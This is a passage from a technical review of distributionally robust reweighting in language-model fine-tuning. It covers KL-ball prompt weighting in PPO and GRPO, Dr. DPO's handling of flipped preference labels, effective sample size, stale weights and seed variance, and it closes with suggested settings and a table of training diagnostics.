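Even an exactly solved adversary adds noise, because unequal weights leave fewer prompts to average over. For weights q that sum to 1, the effective sample size is

n_eff = 1/Σ q².

The effective sample size of the prompt weights q is n_eff = 1/Σ q². It is n when n prompts have equal weights and 1 when one prompt has all the weight. The weights in the four-prompt example at ρ = 0.1 were about 0.145, 0.18, 0.23 and 0.445. Their squares sum to 0.304, so the effective sample size is 3.3 out of 4. If the prompts' gradients have independent noise with the same variance v, the weighted gradient has variance v · Σ q², or v/n_eff.

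Larger batches allow a stronger tilt. Suppose four prompts in a batch of 64 share a low value and the other 60 share a higher one. With a fixed KL radius, the size of the gap between the two values doesn't affect the worst-case weights, because λ scales with the gap.

| KL radius ρ | Multiplier on each low-value prompt | Effective sample size | Noise variance relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
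| 0.01 | 1.6 | 62.5 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 49.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 20.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| ln 16 ≈ 2.77 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

At a radius of 1, the trainer would need almost six times as many prompts to get the noise back to its original level. By Jensen's inequality, an adversary that uses its full KL radius ρ leaves an effective sample size, n_eff, of at most n · exp(−ρ). The true figure can be much lower, as the table shows. A chi-squared ball controls the noise directly, since n_eff equals n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence of the weights from uniform. A chi-squared radius of 0.1 therefore keeps n_eff at or above about 91 per cent of the batch size.

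Effective sample size can look adequate even when much of the weight produces no gradient. If the policy fails every attempt at the four low-value prompts, GRPO gives all those responses an advantage of zero. At a radius of 1, those prompts hold 59 per cent of the weight, so only the 41 per cent on the other 60 prompts can contribute to the gradient.

Panaganti and colleagues measured how concentrated the adversary's weights became in their smaller study on the MATH benchmark. With fixed classes as groups, the weights collapsed onto about 12 groups. With smoothed scores, about 24 groups stayed active throughout training, and worst-group accuracy was 1.9 points higher. The smoothing may have caused the gain, but the two versions also differ in how they form groups.

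The configuration includes two further safeguards, but neither seems to have much effect. One mixes 1 per cent of uniform weight into the adversary's distribution, but the stated update multiplies advantages by the unmixed weights. The other caps weights at 15, which a bin reaches only when its score exceeds 4.2. Standardised advantages usually give mean losses near zero, far below that threshold.

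Binning prompts by estimated success rate also adds noise, which Panaganti and colleagues list among the method's limitations. With 256 prompts per step and 14,100 in the dataset, each prompt is sampled about once every 55 steps. After the first visit, its estimated pass@8 is either 0 or 1, so every prompt starts in the lowest or highest bin. Filling the window of eight visits takes about 440 steps. Even then, the estimate for a prompt with a true pass@8 of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly the width of two bins.

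### Faulty data attracts weight

An adversary that puts more weight on high-loss examples does so whether the loss comes from a weakness of the policy or a mistake in the data. Suppose 1 per cent of maths problems have a wrong answer key, so that correct solutions score 0, and the policy does equally well on all the others. At a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary gives the faulty problems 8 per cent of the weight. In GRPO this mostly wastes the weight, but in preference training it does harm, because a wrong label points the gradient the wrong way.

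Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, deal with wrong labels by reversing the exponential. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

−β′ · ln E[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

where ℓ is the DPO loss on a comparison and β′ is a temperature. Each comparison's weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), so the comparisons that the policy already fits count most. In the paper's two-pair example, a correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 2 and 0. KLDPO's weights at the same temperature would be 0 and 2. At the recommended β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's weights are a milder 1.42 and 0.58.

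The Gibbs step shows that the objective equals the minimum over Q of E_Q[ℓ] + β′ · KL(Q‖P). The weights therefore give the most favourable distribution near the data, although Wu and colleagues describe them as a worst case. Because the weights and the policy minimise the same quantity, there is no opposing learner to make training cycle.

The difference is clearest in the gradients. Let p be the probability of the recorded preference under the policy's implied rewards. Ordinary DPO scales a comparison's gradient by 1 − p. Dr. DPO multiplies this by p^(1/β′), and KLDPO by p^(−1/τ). The resulting factor for a probably mislabelled pair, with p = 0.05, is 1.9 times that for an undecided pair, with p = 0.5, in DPO, 0.19 times in Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, and 19 times in KLDPO at τ = 1.

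Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on a public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset after flipping some of the labels. The table shows how often the trained model's implied reward ranked the preferred response higher.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 66.2 | +2.6 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | +3.1 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 64.2 | +2.9 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | +4.1 |
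| 40% | 55.2 | 58.8 | +3.6 |

Most of the gain is already there when no labels are flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the original labels, which is plausible, but the weights might also help in some other way. With GPT-4 as the judge, Dr. DPO won 56.7 per cent of comparisons when trained on the original labels and 61.7 per cent when 40 per cent of them were flipped. Wrong labels are unlikely to improve a model, so this five-point rise suggests that the win rates are noisy.

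Dr. DPO gives less weight to correct but unusual preferences as well as to flipped labels, because both have a low p. The flipping experiments can't detect this problem. Training starts with p = 0.5 for every pair, so early updates determine which pairs get more weight later. If a small group of annotators has different preferences from the majority, Dr. DPO will tend to give those preferences little weight, whereas group DRO would give them more. A developer has to judge whether high losses in the data come mainly from mistakes or from neglected cases.

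In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt the reversed weights to training without known correct answers. The model answers each question 32 times and treats the most common answer as correct. When the vote is split, the method lowers the temperature for that question, which concentrates the weight on pairs that the policy already ranks as the vote does. They prove that this reduces an upper bound on the update's size. With worst-case weights, lowering the temperature would raise the same bound.

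They also report that their method collapsed in 2 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 3 for each of two rival voting methods and 11 for a method that rewards confidence. The difference between 2 and 3 is too small to attribute to the weights, and the method also replays cached answers to prevent forgetting. The weights cannot help when the most common answer is wrong.

### When large networks fit everything

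Reweighting the training cases changes the trained model only if the model cannot fit every case perfectly. If it can, a perfect fit has zero loss under any weights, so all weightings share the same solutions.

Weights still affect how training reaches the solution. For example, if two cases depend on separate parameters and have weights of 1.8 and 0.2 under a squared loss, each step with a step size of 0.1 removes 18 per cent of the first error and 2 per cent of the second. After 10 steps, 14 per cent of the first error and 82 per cent of the second remain. After 300 steps, less than 0.3 per cent of either remains. In this example the weights act as separate learning rates, and their effect lasts only if training stops early or a penalty prevents a perfect fit.

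In supervised learning, a central objection to group DRO was that reweighting may have little effect on overparameterised networks. Sagawa and colleagues stressed the need for regularisation when they applied the method to neural networks in 2020. Zhai and colleagues later proved that, under a broad family of reweighting schemes, overparameterised networks end up close to the solution ordinary training would reach. Papers responding to this criticism showed that weights can keep their effect if the loss function's tail decays slowly enough.

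In language-model training, contradictory preference labels rule out a perfect fit, so weights on comparisons have a lasting effect, good or bad. PPO has no fixed answers to memorise, but prompt weights can still stop mattering. A fully flexible policy with a drift penalty has the same optimum under every prompt weighting, and GRPO's advantages vanish once all responses to a prompt are correct. Most runs stop well before that point. Mandal and colleagues, for instance, made a single pass over 5,000 items. In such short runs, worst-case weights mainly speed up learning on some prompts and slow it on others, and longer training or a higher learning rate might bring the same gains without an adversary. None of the robust PPO experiments separately tests whether they would.

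### Old samples and stale weights

PPO takes several gradient steps on the same responses, and each step changes the policy. If the trainer computes the weights only once per round, they are based on an outdated policy by the last pass.

The resulting error grows as λ shrinks. If a prompt's value rises by 0.1 during the round while the others stay the same, its correct weight relative to theirs falls by a factor of exp(0.1/λ). The old weight is then 12 per cent too high at λ = 0.888, but more than seven times the correct weight at λ = 0.05.

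Recomputing the weights before each step causes a different problem if they depend on the clipped PPO loss. When a response has a negative advantage and its probability has risen by accident, the clip does not apply. With A = −1 and a probability ratio of 2, the loss is 2 instead of 1. At λ = 0.5, this extra loss multiplies the weight by about 7.4, and the ratio itself also doubles the gradient. A good response that passes its clipping limit keeps its weight but has no gradient.

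Clipping also reduces the effect of large weights. Suppose an ordinary prompt's update raises the log-probability of its good tokens by 0.03 per pass, and a weight of 9.5 increases this to 0.285. The clip takes effect at ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, so the heavily weighted tokens stop moving after one pass. After four passes the ordinary tokens have moved by 0.12, so the heavily weighted tokens have moved only about 2.4 times as far, despite their weight of 9.5.

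Jin and colleagues recompute their span weights for each of the two training batches in a round, but the second batch comes from a slightly older policy than the one being updated. Their λ is large relative to the spread of the losses, so stale weights should do little harm. A developer who uses a much smaller λ should take fewer steps per round or compute the weights from fresh samples.

### Training curves, seeds and scale

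Jin and colleagues published the most detailed training curves for a KL-ball method inside PPO. Both of their robust versions reached 80 per cent of their own peak return within about the first third of training, while PPO and RTO took more than twice as many steps. The robust versions also had lower losses for the critic and on the auxiliary pretraining text. None of the curves diverges.

These curves are weaker evidence of stability than they look. The robust runs started with half the baselines' policy KL coefficient. Because the token rewards include the drift penalty, the lower coefficient alone raises the return for a given amount of drift. PPO also lacks the token rewards derived from the DPO model, so its returns and critic losses are on a different scale. Each method was run with only one seed, so the curves don't show how much they would vary between runs.

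Smooth training can also mean that a policy has stopped exploring. *DVPO* (2025) discusses PPO with a robust Bellman update, which makes the critic's predictions pessimistic by taking a worst case at each step. That method had low variance during learning but explored too little.

In *QLPO* (2026), the average accuracy of plain GRPO over five benchmarks had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points. By this measure, Prompt-GDRO's single-seed gains of 3.3 to 5.5 points in average accuracy are too large to be seed noise alone.

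Individual benchmarks vary much more. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) repeated GRPO three times on Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models that Panaganti and colleagues used. The eight scores on four maths benchmarks varied between runs by ±0.7 to ±7.7 points. A gain of a few points on one benchmark from one run, such as the 4.1 points on GSM8K for the KL version of DRTO, is therefore hard to interpret.

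Stability also depends on the radius. In Mandal and colleagues' reward-model experiments with total variation sets, the spread between runs grew with the radius. For Prompt-GDRO, the number of bins matters too. Preliminary sweeps often peaked at around six bins, but Panaganti and colleagues do not consider this result reliable, and the main runs used ten.

The largest policies in the robust PPO and GRPO experiments have 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on a larger model, Llama2-13B, where it won 63.7 per cent of comparisons against 59.1 for DPO, but that method is offline and reverses the worst-case weighting. Frontier models are far larger, and these runs do not show how λ, the batch size and the learning rate should change with scale.

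Panaganti and colleagues work at Tencent AI Lab, and Dr. DPO has several authors at Alibaba, but a company's lab publishing an objective is not evidence that the company's released models use it. Panaganti and colleagues call their paper an exploratory report, and its experiments are on base models trained for research.

### Settings and diagnostics

For prompt weights, the safest starting point is to solve the KL problem exactly on the whole batch, using rewards averaged over several responses per prompt, and to treat the weights as constants when differentiating. A KL radius between 0.01 and 0.1 keeps the noise moderate in the 64-prompt example. Experiments give some indirect support for the lower end of this range. Jin and colleagues used 0.01, and Mandal and colleagues got their best PPO results with a total variation ball of radius 0.1, which contains every KL ball of radius 0.02 or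 less.

If group weights must carry over between batches, a moving average is safer than a running total, and the policy should learn more slowly than the adversary. The groups should be fixed topics or tasks, so that worst-group accuracy keeps its meaning.

Each robust run needs a control with a radius of zero and otherwise identical code, reward scaling, batch size and drift penalty. Both need several seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points, three seeds per method are enough to detect a difference of about 1.1 points at two standard errors. If it is 5 points, as it can be on a single benchmark, five seeds per method can detect only differences above about 6 points. Wang and colleagues report the final checkpoint rather than the best one because developers can't know in advance when a run will start to degrade. Robust PPO experiments should do the same or choose the checkpoint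 using separate data.

The following measurements add little overhead during training. The threshold for effective sample size is a rule of thumb, based on the point where the variance of the gradient noise doubles.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | Below half of the batch | Reduce ρ or enlarge the batch |
| Weight on prompts whose responses all earn the same reward | A large or growing share | Sample more responses, or weight prompts by estimated regret |
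| The 50 prompts with the most weight, read by a person | Wrong answer keys, flipped labels or impossible tasks | Correct or remove them before raising ρ |
| λ divided by the standard deviation of the values | Close to zero or jumping between batches | Reduce ρ and check the reward scale |
| Share of clipped tokens on heavily weighted prompts | Much higher than on other prompts | Take fewer passes or lower the learning rate |
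| Group weights over time | The largest weight moves repeatedly between the same groups | Smooth the scores or slow the policy |
| Accuracy on the worst fixed group of held-out prompts | No improvement over the zero-radius control | Remove the adversary |
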